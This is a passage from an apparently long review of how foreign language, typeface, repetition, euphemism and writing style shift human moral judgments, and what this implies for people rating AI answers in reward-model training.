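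The two versions of this account make different predictions about Venetian. Geipel's team suggested that memories of childhood prohibitions are easier to retrieve in the language the child heard them in. If so, Venetian should work like a native language, because about three-quarters of Peressotti's Venetian speakers had learned it before the age of five. Peressotti and colleagues instead emphasise schools, churches, public institutions and the media, where Italians use Italian and neither Venetian nor English. On their version, Venetian should work more like a foreign language, which fits the regional results better. Both versions also predict that people forget ordinary rules about lying, cheating and queueing when they use a foreign language, but the largest experiments on everyday judgments found almost no effect.

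Another possibility is that a foreign language makes people think harder. Of Costa's participants, 60% solved at least one of three logical reasoning problems in the foreign language, compared with 47% in the native language. Later studies that Hu and colleagues cite found no such difference. Hu's participants spent longer on each dilemma without becoming more utilitarian, so they may have spent the extra time reading.

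Reading in a foreign language also takes more mental effort, but effort alone would not obviously favour the utilitarian answer. Costa and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments, people under mental load gave fewer utilitarian answers, because weighing outcomes takes effort. If effort were the main influence, a foreign language should have made people less willing to push the man.

### Rule-following and outcome-seeking

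People who say "yes" to pushing the man may care more about the five lives or less about the rule against killing, and their answer alone doesn't show which. Psychologists separate the two explanations with a method called process dissociation, which uses pairs of dilemmas. In one of Peressotti's pairs, a police officer considers torturing a suspect to find hidden bombs. In the first version, the bombs could injure many people, so torture would lead to a better outcome but break the rule against harm. In the second version, the bombs only spray paint, so torture would break the rule and also lead to a worse outcome.

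The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. Otherwise, the person follows the rule against harm with probability D, and accepts the harm if neither consideration decides the matter. The person therefore rejects the harm in the paint version with probability U + (1 − U)D, and in the injury version with probability (1 − U)D. Subtracting the second from the first gives the two scores:

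U = P(no, paint version) − P(no, injury version)

D = P(no, injury version) / (1 − U).

Peressotti and colleagues excluded one of their ten pairs, about abortion, from the analysis because most participants approved of the act even in the version designed to be rejected. Across the other nine pairs, 84% of answers rejected the harm when the benefit was trivial and 51% when it was large. These rates give a U of 0.33 and a D of 0.51/0.67, or about 0.76.

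Peressotti and colleagues found that average D, which measures rule-following, was 0.74 in Italian and 0.69 in English among 310 Italian–English bilinguals. Among 298 Italian–Venetian bilinguals, it was 0.77 in Italian and 0.70 in Venetian. U, which measures concern for outcomes, fell by about 0.03 in both groups, but the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that using English or Venetian weakens rule-following, especially in less proficient speakers, and does not strengthen concern for outcomes. This counts against the idea that a foreign language makes people better utilitarians.

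The yes-or-no answers to the first type of dilemma, where harm brings a large benefit, did not differ significantly between languages. This is because lower rule-following makes people more likely to accept the harm, while lower outcome-seeking makes them less likely to. In the English group, the average scores imply that acceptance rose only from about 53% to 54% when the benefit was large, but from about 17% to 21% when it was trivial. Most of the change therefore seems to be greater acceptance of harm that hardly helped anyone.

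Careless answers could produce much the same pattern. If people reading in English answered one question in ten at random, D and U would fall from their Italian averages to about 0.70 and 0.33, close to the 0.69 and 0.34 that Peressotti and colleagues found. Guessing would also be more common among weaker speakers. Guessing cannot explain Costa's much larger footbridge effect, but it could explain a good part of these differences even if people's moral views stayed the same.

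Hu's second study used the same method and found no significant effect on either score, but its estimates were almost the same as Peressotti's for English: drops of 0.05 in D and 0.03 in U. It had about a fifth as many participants, too few to distinguish changes of this size from chance.

*Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a related method that also measures people's preference for doing nothing. The review allows that the language effect may be small and unreliable, or that a foreign language may affect moral answers in several separate ways.

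### When a foreign language weakens a framing effect

A foreign language can reduce a bias caused by wording instead of adding one. Hu and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Boaz Keysar, Sayuri Hayakawa and Sun Gyu An, which found that people reading the disease problem in a foreign language were less influenced by whether the options described lives saved or lives lost.

A developer therefore can't estimate the influence of wording by measuring each feature alone and adding up the results. Suppose 70% of people reading in their native language choose the sure option when they read about survivors, and 30% when they read about deaths. For people reading in a foreign language, suppose the figures are 60% and 40%. The foreign language lowers the rate by ten points when the wording is about survivors and raises it by ten when the wording is about deaths. In a dataset with equal numbers of both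 wordings, the average would be 50% in either language, so the developer would see no language effect.

People do not necessarily judge better in a foreign language. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments in which using one made people more likely to believe fake news and to agree with whatever a question proposes, a habit called acquiescence. Acquiescence might also explain the footbridge results, because a "yes" usually means pushing the man. In one experiment that Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues review, researchers reversed the question and asked whether participants would let five people die. Intermediate speakers were still more willing to sacrifice the man in the foreign language, which a habit of saying "yes" would not explain. A similar question produced no effect among highly proficient speakers.

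### What this means for raters

None of these experiments asked people to rate AI answers for training, so applying their results to labels means extrapolating. The InstructGPT survey results do not include raters' first languages, which makes it hard to tell how many work in a second language. Even first languages would not show which raters use English as a foreign language, which Geipel and colleagues define as one learned in a classroom, away from places where native speakers commonly use it. A Filipino rater who studied other subjects in English and uses it at work does not fit that definition well. On Peressotti's account, such a rater should also have better access to moral rules in English than an Italian student would.

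If the effect does carry over, its size depends on the share of raters working in a foreign language. Suppose half of them do, and native readers are evenly split on a personal dilemma. With a g of 0.32, 64% of the foreign-language readers would approve, bringing overall approval to 57%. With the g of 0.01 that the second-largest everyday experiment found, overall approval would stay at 50%. The effect would therefore shift a dataset of sacrificial dilemmas much more than a collection of ordinary questions.

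Using preference pairs instead of single verdicts gives some protection against the effects of judging in a foreign language. If the language makes a rater more lenient about everything, it raises the rater's opinion of both answers equally, and the Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between them. The language would still affect the comparison when the answers take different moral positions, for example if one recommends breaking a promise to help more people and the other recommends keeping it.

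Any extra random labels would pull every clear majority closer to an even split, without favouring one position. If nine in ten careful raters prefer an honest answer to a deceptive one, and a tenth of all labels become random, the recorded share drops from 90% to 86%. The reward difference between the two answers then falls from about 2.2 to 1.8, so the reward model underestimates how much honesty matters to people.

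American raters and Filipino or Bangladeshi raters who all work in English also differ in culture and experience, so comparing their judgments can't isolate the effect of language. None of Costa's Korean participants would push the man when asked in their native language, which shows how large such differences can be. A fair test would randomly assign bilingual raters to judge the same answers in one language or the other, using careful translations. Translation can still alter an answer's politeness and formality, so the researchers would have to check that they were not measuring a change of tone.

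## Ease of reading and repetition

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy a text feels to read and take in. Reading in a foreign language takes extra effort, as does reading pale grey italics in one's own. Changing the typeface alters fluency without changing the words, so it isolates the feeling of ease better than translation does. Repeating a text also makes it easier to take in, but repetition can dull people's emotions too.

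### Ease as a source of information

The usual theory is that people treat how easy a text is to read as information about the text. They notice whether it is easy, but are poor at telling why. Familiar statements are easier to take in than new ones, so a reader may mistake the ease that comes from clear printing for familiarity, and then take familiarity as a sign of truth. Ease is also mildly pleasant. In 2001, Piotr Winkielman and John Cacioppo recorded more activity in the muscles used for smiling when people could identify a picture easily. A reader who attributes that pleasant feeling to the text will think better of it.

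The theory also predicts when ease of reading should have little or no effect. Readers who realise that the typeface is making a text hard to read should no longer judge the text more harshly for it. Readers who see only one typeface should hardly notice it, so a sudden switch from difficult to easy text should have more influence than text that is easy throughout.

*Processing of veracity cues* describes the classic experiment on truth, which Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz published in 1999. Participants read statements in black or yellow on a white background and judged whether each was true. They called the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones somewhat more often, whether or not they were actually true. The effect was small (d = 0.13) and may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe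 and Heck (2025) ran two experiments with high-contrast and low-contrast text, including unexpected switches between them. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them truer.

Readers may also judge the writer by how easy the text is to read. In experiments published in 2006, Daniel Oppenheimer found that people thought an author less intelligent when the text used needlessly long words, and also when the same text was printed in a typeface that was hard to read. Long words might make an author seem pretentious, but the typeface is no evidence of the author's ability. *Illusory implications*, a 2025 paper on how passing exposure to an idea can create a belief, describes a broader tendency to judge things more favourably when they are easy to think about.

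### Moral cases in easy and difficult typefaces

If a text seems better when it is easy to read, the act it describes might seem better too. Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009) tested this in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer*. Participants read a series of descriptions of moral violations, such as a family eating its dead dog, in easy or difficult typefaces. Some descriptions were as easy to read as the ones before them, while others were unexpectedly easy or difficult. Participants rated the violations in the unexpectedly easy descriptions as less wrong than those in the unexpectedly difficult ones.

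*Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?* (Nadarevic and Kroneisen, 2020) reports five studies, with 694 participants, that failed to reproduce this result. Two studies varied the background behind the text, two varied the typeface, and one varied the spaces between words. They included breaches of convention as well as moral violations, in case the effect depended on the type of case. Ease of reading made no difference to wrongness ratings in any study, whereas participants' emotional reactions to the cases mattered a great deal. Since the original finding came from a single experiment, these five failures are good reason to doubt it.

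Other researchers instead expected difficult text to make people think more carefully and rely less on their first emotional reaction, because readers would take the difficulty as a sign that something needs attention. Spears, Fernández-Linsenbarth and colleagues (2018), in *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas*, gave 51 Spanish psychology students versions of the crying-baby dilemma and of another about escaping from a burning building. Each student read one block in a clear typeface and another in pale grey italics, and rated on a six-point scale how appropriate it would be to cause the death. The average rating was 3.29 in the grey italics and 3.01 in the clear typeface.

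The whole difference came from the students who started with the difficult typeface. They averaged 3.61 in the first block and 3.06 after the switch to clear print. Students who started with clear print averaged 2.96 in both blocks. The finding therefore depends on 26 people's ratings of two moral dilemmas each. In the first block alone, the difference between the groups is a d of about 0.56, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 1.1.

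The students' behaviour also gives little evidence that they thought harder. They did not spend reliably longer on the difficult text, and the typeface affected personal and impersonal dilemmas about equally, although Spears and colleagues had expected a larger effect on the personal ones. The wider claim that difficult typefaces improve reasoning is disputed, because later researchers failed to reproduce some of the early results.

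The largest set of positive results concerns companies. In *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*, Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022) described good or bad corporate conduct in either Arial, a plain typeface, or Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. Participants rated how ethical the conduct was on a seven-point scale. In the first study, 470 people in Algeria and France rated misconduct 2.49 on average in Brush Script and 2.13 in Arial (d of roughly 0.26). In the second, 503 online workers rated a car company's environmental violations 2.29 on average in Brush Script and 1.81 in Arial (d of roughly 0.37). Participants considered the misconduct clearly unethical in both typefaces.

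The typeface made no significant difference to ratings of good conduct in these two studies. Some participants may have struggled to read Brush Script and answered near the middle of the scale, which would raise ratings of misconduct and lower ratings of good conduct. But ratings of good conduct fell only from 5.45 to 5.36 in the first study and from 6.10 to 5.98 in the second, so this is unlikely to explain the whole result.

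A third study, with 708 participants, found the pattern only among people who strongly agreed with statements such as the claim that what is ethical varies between situations and societies. Even among them, the effect on ratings of misconduct did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Grolleau and colleagues point out that the rival theories predict opposite results. If easy reading is pleasant and that pleasure makes the act seem better, people should judge wrongdoing more harshly when it is described in a difficult typeface, as Laham and colleagues found. If difficulty makes people deliberate, they should judge it more leniently, as Grolleau's participants did. In the second study, people who read Brush Script also reported more deliberation, but this explained only a small part of the effect. It is also unclear why deliberation should favour the company. Grolleau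 and colleagues suggest that readers may think of excuses, such as a firm polluting to stay competitive and protect jobs, but a careful reader could just as well think of the people harmed by the pollution.

The studies used different cases and questions, so both effects could be real. A difficult typeface might affect judgments of a story about eating a dog differently from judgments of a report about a polluter. But a developer who wanted to correct moral labels for the typeface would not know whether to make them harsher or more lenient, and Nadarevic and Kroneisen's results suggest that no correction may be needed.

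### Hearing about the same wrong again

Repetition affects belief much more dependably. People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies' tendency to report larger effects, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). It was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for standard statements such as trivia (0.41).

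The effect does not seem to require exact repetition. It was at least as large when the second statement paraphrased the first, although only 16 of the 366 results came from such experiments. Ease of recognising the letters therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Repetition may also make the meaning easier to process, or it may strengthen the links between the ideas in memory.

Repetition can also make moral judgments more lenient. *Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2019) found that people considered it less unethical to publish and share a fake news headline they had already seen. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik and colleagues, 2025), a registered report, confirmed this with a larger and more recent set of headlines. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) extended the finding to business misconduct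 and everyday wrongs. Across its seven experiments with 3,301 people, participants judged acts less unethical and less deserving of punishment after repeatedly reading the same description.

These experiments took place in single sessions, with only minutes between readings. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested whether the effect would persist amid the distractions of daily life. For 15 days they texted five headlines a day to 607 American online workers, who texted back ratings of how interesting each one was. The headlines described corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On the sixteenth day, participants rated 16 false headlines, eight from the texts and eight new.

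In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with positive stereotypes, such as "Women are nurturing". Participants first saw half of the stereotypes once, for two seconds each. Then 90 of them rated how true all the stereotypes were, and another 90 rated how wrong it would be to apply them to someone they had just met.

| Experiment | Judgment, from 0 to 100 | New items | Repeated items |
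|---|---|---|---|
| Pillai and colleagues | How true the headline is | 47.33 | 51.12 |
| Pillai and colleagues | How unethical the act is | 80.85 | 79.40 |
| Mattavelli and colleagues | How true the stereotype is | 63.20 | 65.60 |
| Mattavelli and colleagues | How wrong it is to apply it | 44.20 | 42.10 |

Both moral effects are small. Pillai and colleagues report a d_z of 0.12, about half that in earlier laboratory experiments with similar headlines. Mattavelli and colleagues report a larger d_z of 0.27, but that is because each participant rated the old and new stereotypes very similarly. Their difference of 2.1 points gives a d of only about 0.13 relative to the spread between participants. An effect of that size would move an even split by five or six percentage points.

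In the texting study, each further repetition had a smaller effect. In the best-fitting statistical model, each doubling of the number of viewings lowered the unethicality rating by about 0.55 points. Someone who had seen a headline 16 times would rate the act about 2.2 points lower than someone reading it for the first time, and a quarter of that drop would come from the second viewing.

In the texting study, repetition made participants more inclined to believe the headlines but slightly less condemning of the acts, even though believing that a wrong really happened might be expected to increase condemnation. This was probably because repetition made them less angry. Lower anger statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the drop in condemnation, and a sense that the acts were less unusual accounted for a smaller part. Such an analysis cannot prove that anger was the cause, but Effron's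 experiments provide more direct evidence. When he told participants to base their judgments on reason rather than emotion, repetition no longer made a difference. Repetition therefore probably softens moral judgments more by dulling emotion than by making the text easier to read.

Repetition can also make an act seem worse, because several sources reporting the same wrong suggest that it is notorious. *Normalizing* (Lewis, 2025), a column of research abstracts, includes five experiments by Daniel Effron and William Brady in which 3,939 participants read about corporate wrongs from three different sources. When the researchers also mentioned more than a million negative reactions to each repeated wrong, participants still felt less strongly about it but no longer condemned it less.

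### Raters who see many similar items

Typeface is unlikely to matter much for preference pairs, because a labelling interface can show both answers in the same font. The answers may still differ in polish or layout, which the typeface experiments did not test.

Repetition is harder to avoid. InstructGPT's raters ranked up to nine answers to one prompt, so they could meet the same claim several times within minutes. If six of nine answers give the same wrong explanation of a legal right in different words, that explanation may seem more credible by the sixth answer than it did at first, and the rater may mark down an answer that gives the correct one. The label would then favour the claim the language model produces most often.

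A rater who checks facts from the start should be less vulnerable to repetition. Ye and colleagues found an effect of only 0.10, not clearly different from zero, when participants judged the truth of statements on first seeing them, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task instead. This protection seems to last only about two days, but raters usually spend less time than that on one prompt. A rater who reads all nine answers for general quality, and thinks about accuracy only when ranking them, would be less protected.

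The order in which raters see moral cases can affect their labels. If every rater judges the same 200 cases of deceit in the same order, and their anger fades as they go, the later cases will receive milder labels than equally serious earlier ones. A model trained on these labels could learn that the kinds of deceit shown later are less serious. If each rater gets a different random order, the fading affects all the cases about equally, so their ranking should stay the same even though the average verdict becomes milder.

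The experiments do not show how strongly anger would fade in such a session, because participants saw the same descriptions again, whereas raters mostly see new cases of a familiar kind. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to occur when people read different descriptions of the same wrongdoing, but they did not test this. Two hundred separate deceits differ even more from the experiments, because the wrongdoing itself changes each time. Raters may also compare cases, so a minor lie may seem milder after a major fraud because of the contrast rather than repetition.

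Comparing answers in pairs may not cancel out the fading. If a harmful answer bothers a rater less late in a session than early on, the rater's preference for a harmless answer weakens, and the reward model learns a smaller penalty for the harm. Raters who apply a written rule may be less affected than those who record their first reaction, because Effron's participants did not show the effect when they judged by reason.

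## Politeness, formality and the style of moral reasoning

Making a moral argument more polite, formal or warm means rewording it, which can easily add or drop a reason. Perhaps because of this, few experiments vary only an argument's politeness or formality and then ask people whether they agree with it. Most of the evidence concerns related questions, such as how euphemisms affect judgments of an act, or how a chatbot's manner affects trust in it. Researchers have also asked people to rate moral reasoning by humans and by AI systems, but the two differ in style and usually in content too.

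### Euphemism, courtesy and warmth

A euphemism replaces a harsh term with a milder one. In experiments with 1,906 US residents, published in 2021, Alexander Walker and colleagues described acts in either agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". Participants judged the acts more favourably when the terms were agreeable. They also considered both kinds of description largely truthful, so a writer can use euphemisms to soften readers' judgments without seeming to lie.

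The difference shrank, but did not disappear, when participants also read a detailed account of the act. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from missing information. Someone who reads only "enhanced interrogation" may imagine something milder than someone who reads "torture", so the two may be judging different events. Only the difference that remains after a full description is clearly an effect of wording. Many of the moral cases that raters see are a sentence or two long, so what raters imagine can depend heavily on the choice of term.

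Politeness affects how a chatbot addresses the user rather than how it describes an act. Researchers have compared the answers that chatbot users preferred with those they rejected, using open-ended English questions and pairs of answers with similar meanings. Politeness strategies, such as thanking or apologising, barely differed between the two groups. Users may still care about politeness. Developers have already trained chatbots to be polite, so both answers in a pair are usually polite, and politeness can't explain many of the users' choices. Testing whether it matters to users would require including some rude answers.

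*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao directly varied a chatbot's warmth. The 447 participants, mostly young, well-educated people in Chinese cities, first talked to the chatbot about stress for about six minutes. The chatbot was either warm, expressing care and using emojis, or formal and efficient. Participants then read a dilemma with or without a risk of death, and the chatbot gave a pre-written answer that either accepted a harm for the greater good or refused to cause it.

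Style alone had little effect. Participants did not generally see the warm chatbot as more capable of moral feeling, or the formal one as more capable of moral choice. But when nobody's life was at risk, they tended to trust the warm chatbot more and to credit it with more moral feeling. In life-or-death cases, they credited the formal chatbot with more moral feeling and more capacity for moral choice, particularly when it recommended the sacrifice.

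These results need confirmation. The eight combinations of style, stakes and verdict had only about 56 participants each, if the groups were equal. Participants also rated the chatbot's apparent character and trustworthiness, not whether its recommendation was right, and people can trust an adviser while rejecting the advice. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people to imagine consulting a chatbot about a moral dilemma. Those who considered such chatbots more likeable and intelligent also considered them more moral. This correlation between answers to one questionnaire also cannot show that more likeable wording would change anyone's judgment.

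### Dialect and assumptions about the writer

Wording can also suggest who wrote a text. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues studied how this affects labels for offensive language by showing online raters tweets in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Some raters saw only the tweets. The researchers told others the tweet's likely dialect or asked them to consider the writer's likely race. Raters who received either prompt were less likely to label the same tweets as offensive.

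The researchers kept the wording fixed and changed what raters knew about it, which is the reverse of a substitution test. The result suggests that raters judged the tweets by the norms of mainstream English unless they were reminded of the writer's own norms. Some words are insults in one variety of English but neutral or friendly in the other, so the labels from informed raters are probably more accurate. Labels collected without that information affect the systems trained on them. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if its writer was African American.

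Reward models have a similar problem. In 2025, Joel Mire, Sap and colleagues gave reward models paired texts in African American English and mainstream American English. The models often gave the African American English version a lower score. They were also about four percentage points less accurate, on average, at predicting human preferences for texts in that dialect. The bias may come from raters or from the underlying language models, whose training text contains far more mainstream English. Comparing finished reward models cannot separate the two causes.

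### Students and GPT-4 on the same wrongs

A machine passes a Turing test if judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. Philosophers have proposed a comparative moral version, which a machine passes if judges consider its moral answers at least as good as a person's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions with GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI.

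Researchers asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral violations, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. They picked the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared the answers in each pair, without knowing that a machine had written half of them.

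Participants preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of ten qualities. For each quality, Aharoni and colleagues subtracted the number of pairs in which a participant favoured GPT-4 from the number in which the participant favoured the student. The average for agreement was −2.10, so participants sided with GPT-4 in about two more pairs out of ten than with the student. The gap was widest for intelligence (−2.96) and rationality (−2.40), narrower for the writer's virtue (−1.17), and absent for compassion (0.01). Raters might have produced this pattern because they mainly noticed polish or because they noticed better arguments.

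To remove some of the stylistic differences, the researchers corrected the grammar, deleted phrases such as "in my opinion", and limited GPT-4 to 600 characters. GPT-4's answers were still 25% longer on average, at 405 characters against 324. When participants later learned that one answer in each pair came from a chatbot, 80% of them identified it in more than half of the pairs. About 70% said the answers differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length.

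The answers also gave different reasons. On the gunpoint robbery, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man to feed an addiction. GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and autonomy, and added that buying drugs with the stolen money would perpetuate a cycle of addiction. A rater could prefer GPT-4's answer because it sounds more formal, or because it names a right that the student left out. The procedure did not guarantee that both answers in a pair would reach the same verdict, and a difference in verdict would affect agreement directly.

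Warren, Nichols and colleagues (2025) replied to Aharoni and colleagues' study in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, and Aharoni and Eddy Nahmias answered in the same journal. According to Liew and colleagues' summary, the reply by Warren and colleagues suggests that specialised language and advanced linguistic features predispose people to see the AI as morally superior. This explanation is plausible, and Aharoni and colleagues had warned that style and content might be hard to separate. But the original ten pairs of answers cannot show whether it is right, because GPT-4 wrote all the answers on one side, so its vocabulary, its greater length and any better reasons occur together. Analysing the vocabulary in more detail would show more exactly how the answers differ, but not which difference the raters responded to.

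### An expert opponent

The students were beginners, so *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, with an expert. The expert was Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

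GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage. Positive language that only adds encouragement is a surface feature. Moral language is harder to classify because words such as "unfair" and "harm" often state the reason itself. A statistical analysis that controls for moral words may therefore remove some of the substance along with the style.

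AI text tends to differ from human text in several of these ways. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* (2026) found that factual news stories by three AI models contained 54% to 72% fewer informal expressions than stories by people, and more than twice as many words for positive emotions. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) analysed arguments from an experiment with 1,251 participants. The AI arguments had more complex vocabulary and grammar, and more moral language, but were as persuasive as the human ones. If ease of reading were the main influence, the harder text should have persuaded fewer people, though the moral language or the quality of the arguments may have made up for the difficulty.

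### Imitating a style and rewriting an answer

Researchers can reduce the difference in style by having the AI imitate the human writer it is compared with. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) also used Appiah's column, but gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example to follow. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) published these results together with a larger experiment in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*.

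In the first study, participants who compared two unsigned pieces of advice chose GPT-4's 57% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 64%. Online participants chose it 60% of the time, business students 51%, and a panel of ethics scholars and clergy 56%, though only eleven panel members made these comparisons. Other participants, who rated one piece of advice at a time, gave the two sources similar scores.

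GPT-4 therefore did well even when it was told to write like Appiah. Dillion's study gave GPT-4o no writer to imitate, but comparing the two results would not isolate the effect of style, because the studies used different AI models, dilemmas and questions. The results also differ little, since both studies found only a slight advantage for the AI.

Imitation also doesn't guarantee that the styles match. A single column may not convey how a person writes, and the copy may read more smoothly than the original. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Terwiesch says that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade people that their ethical advice is good. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts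 that the average opinion of online workers, who may read quickly and casually, is more reliable than an answer Appiah has thought about at length.

Participants did seem to respond to what the advice said. In the larger experiment, one group chose between a human expert and an AI before seeing any advice, while another saw the advice with its source. In most dilemmas, seeing the advice made people more favourable to the AI, but in four it had the opposite effect. In those four, Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, whereas GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Those four dilemmas were also less emotional than the rest, so the abstractness of GPT-4's advice may not fully explain the effect.

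Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, changed the style of the AI's responses after it had written them. They collected yes-or-no verdicts with short justifications for 60 scenarios from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and davinci-003, which were already outdated when the researchers ran the study in 2024. New participants read a mixture of these responses. For each one, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

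Participants agreed more with the human responses to scenarios without moral stakes, such as when to buy a computer, and more with the AI responses to personal dilemmas. They showed no clear preference in impersonal dilemmas. The researchers then had davinci-003 rewrite davinci-002's justifications in simple language, with fewer than 120 characters and occasional spelling mistakes. Among 77 further participants, the preference for the AI in personal dilemmas disappeared. Garcia and colleagues inferred that linguistic quality probably influences whether people accept a moral judgment.

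The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the preference for davinci-002's original responses was small (d = 0.31) and not statistically significant, so the rewriting had little preference to remove. The comparison that was significant also included davinci-003's responses, which the researchers had not rewritten. In personal dilemmas, davinci-003 accepted the harm less often than the human respondents did. If participants were also reluctant to accept the harm, they may have agreed with davinci-003's verdicts regardless of how it wrote them.

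The rewriting probably removed some of the reasons as well. In one dilemma, a parent can save the rest of the family by killing the oldest son. One of davinci-002's justifications has more than 300 characters and includes two reasons, that human life is inherently valuable and that nobody should have to make such a choice. A 120-character version has room for the verdict and perhaps one of these reasons. The model's instructions were to keep the same meaning, but also to summarise and to avoid abstract concepts, which would exclude a good deal of moral argument.

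### Agreement and beliefs about the author

Style can also influence agreement indirectly, by changing who raters think wrote the text. Garcia's participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time with davinci-002 and 71% with davinci-003. They treated brevity, typos and first-person pronouns as signs of a human author. They also agreed less with responses they attributed to an AI, whoever had written them. But length and typos did not predict agreement in any of the three sets of responses, and first-person pronouns predicted it only in the rewritten set.

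Garcia and colleagues conclude that these features affect agreement only through beliefs about the author. If so, the features should still predict agreement, but more weakly. For example, if a long answer makes an additional 20% of participants suspect that an AI wrote it, and suspicion lowers agreement by ten percentage points, agreement with the long answer falls by two points. An experiment with about 77 participants per set could easily miss a difference that small. The longer answer may also contain more reasons, which could offset that loss. The results therefore do not rule out a direct effect of style.

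It is also unclear whether the belief came before the disagreement. Participants guessed who had written the text after reading it, so someone who disliked a justification may have decided for that reason that a machine had written it. The same doubt applies to *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, which compared GPT-4's psychological advice with expert advice from a Swedish newspaper. Licensed clinicians couldn't tell the two apart, but they rated advice higher for scientific quality and empathy when they believed an expert had written it.

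Meincke's larger experiment, with 642 participants, avoids this problem because the researchers decided at random who would learn the source. Participants chose GPT-4's advice 46.8% of the time when they knew who had written each text, and 53.7% of the time when they didn't. Both groups compared the same pairs of texts, so, chance aside, knowing the source must have caused the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, disclosure lowered the reward for GPT-4's advice by about 0.28 points. Another group, which chose an adviser before seeing any advice, picked the AI only 27.4% of the time, but that group was asked whose advice they would prefer to receive, which is a different question.

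Beliefs about authorship probably matter less for ordinary preference pairs than in a moral Turing test. Raters usually know that an AI wrote both answers, so a general dislike of AI advice cannot favour either one. The problem returns when a dataset mixes human and AI answers without labelling them. Raters who suspect that an AI wrote the polished answers may mark them down, and the reward model would then learn to penalise polish, even though the raters objected to AI authorship.

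### Varying style and reasons separately

Comparing a human's answer with an AI's measures the combined effect of all their differences. To separate the effect of style from that of reasons, researchers need answers in which the two vary independently. For the gunpoint robbery, an editor could rewrite the student's reasons in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's reasons in the student's. With the two originals, this makes four answers, and a separate group of raters would score each one. The ratings below are invented and use a seven-point scale.

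| | Student's style | GPT-4's style |
|---|---|---|
| Student's reasons | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4's reasons | 4.3 | 4.8 |

The two original answers scored 4.0 and 4.8, a difference of 0.8 points. The other two answers show that style accounts for 0.5 of this and the reasons for 0.3. But if GPT-4's original answer had scored 5.2, its style would have added 0.5 points to the student's reasons and 0.9 to GPT-4's own. The effect of style would then depend on the reasons, so a single figure for it would be misleading. Zhang and Zhao's results suggest that this kind of dependence is worth checking for, since the effect of a warm manner in their experiment depended on the stakes.

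None of these moral Turing tests used this design. Meincke's disclosure experiment is the best controlled of them, but it isolates the effect of knowing the source, not the effect of style. A full test would need many cases, because results from only ten pairs could reflect quirks of those particular answers. It would also need independent readers to list the reasons in each version, so that researchers could discard any rewrite that added or dropped a reason.

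Some features of style may be hard to edit out without changing the reasoning. The phrase "right to safety" makes GPT-4's answer more formal but also states one of its reasons, so replacing it with plainer words may weaken the argument. Aharoni and colleagues suggest avoiding the influence of written style by collecting moral responses without words, such as illustrations, although people might then respond to the style of the drawing.

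## Experiments on people who rate AI responses

People who rate AI answers for training mostly read replies to ordinary requests, such as how to cope with stress, so most experiments on them are about judgments of general quality or factual accuracy. A few are about judgments that are partly moral, such as whether a tweet is hateful.

### Confident answers and missed errors

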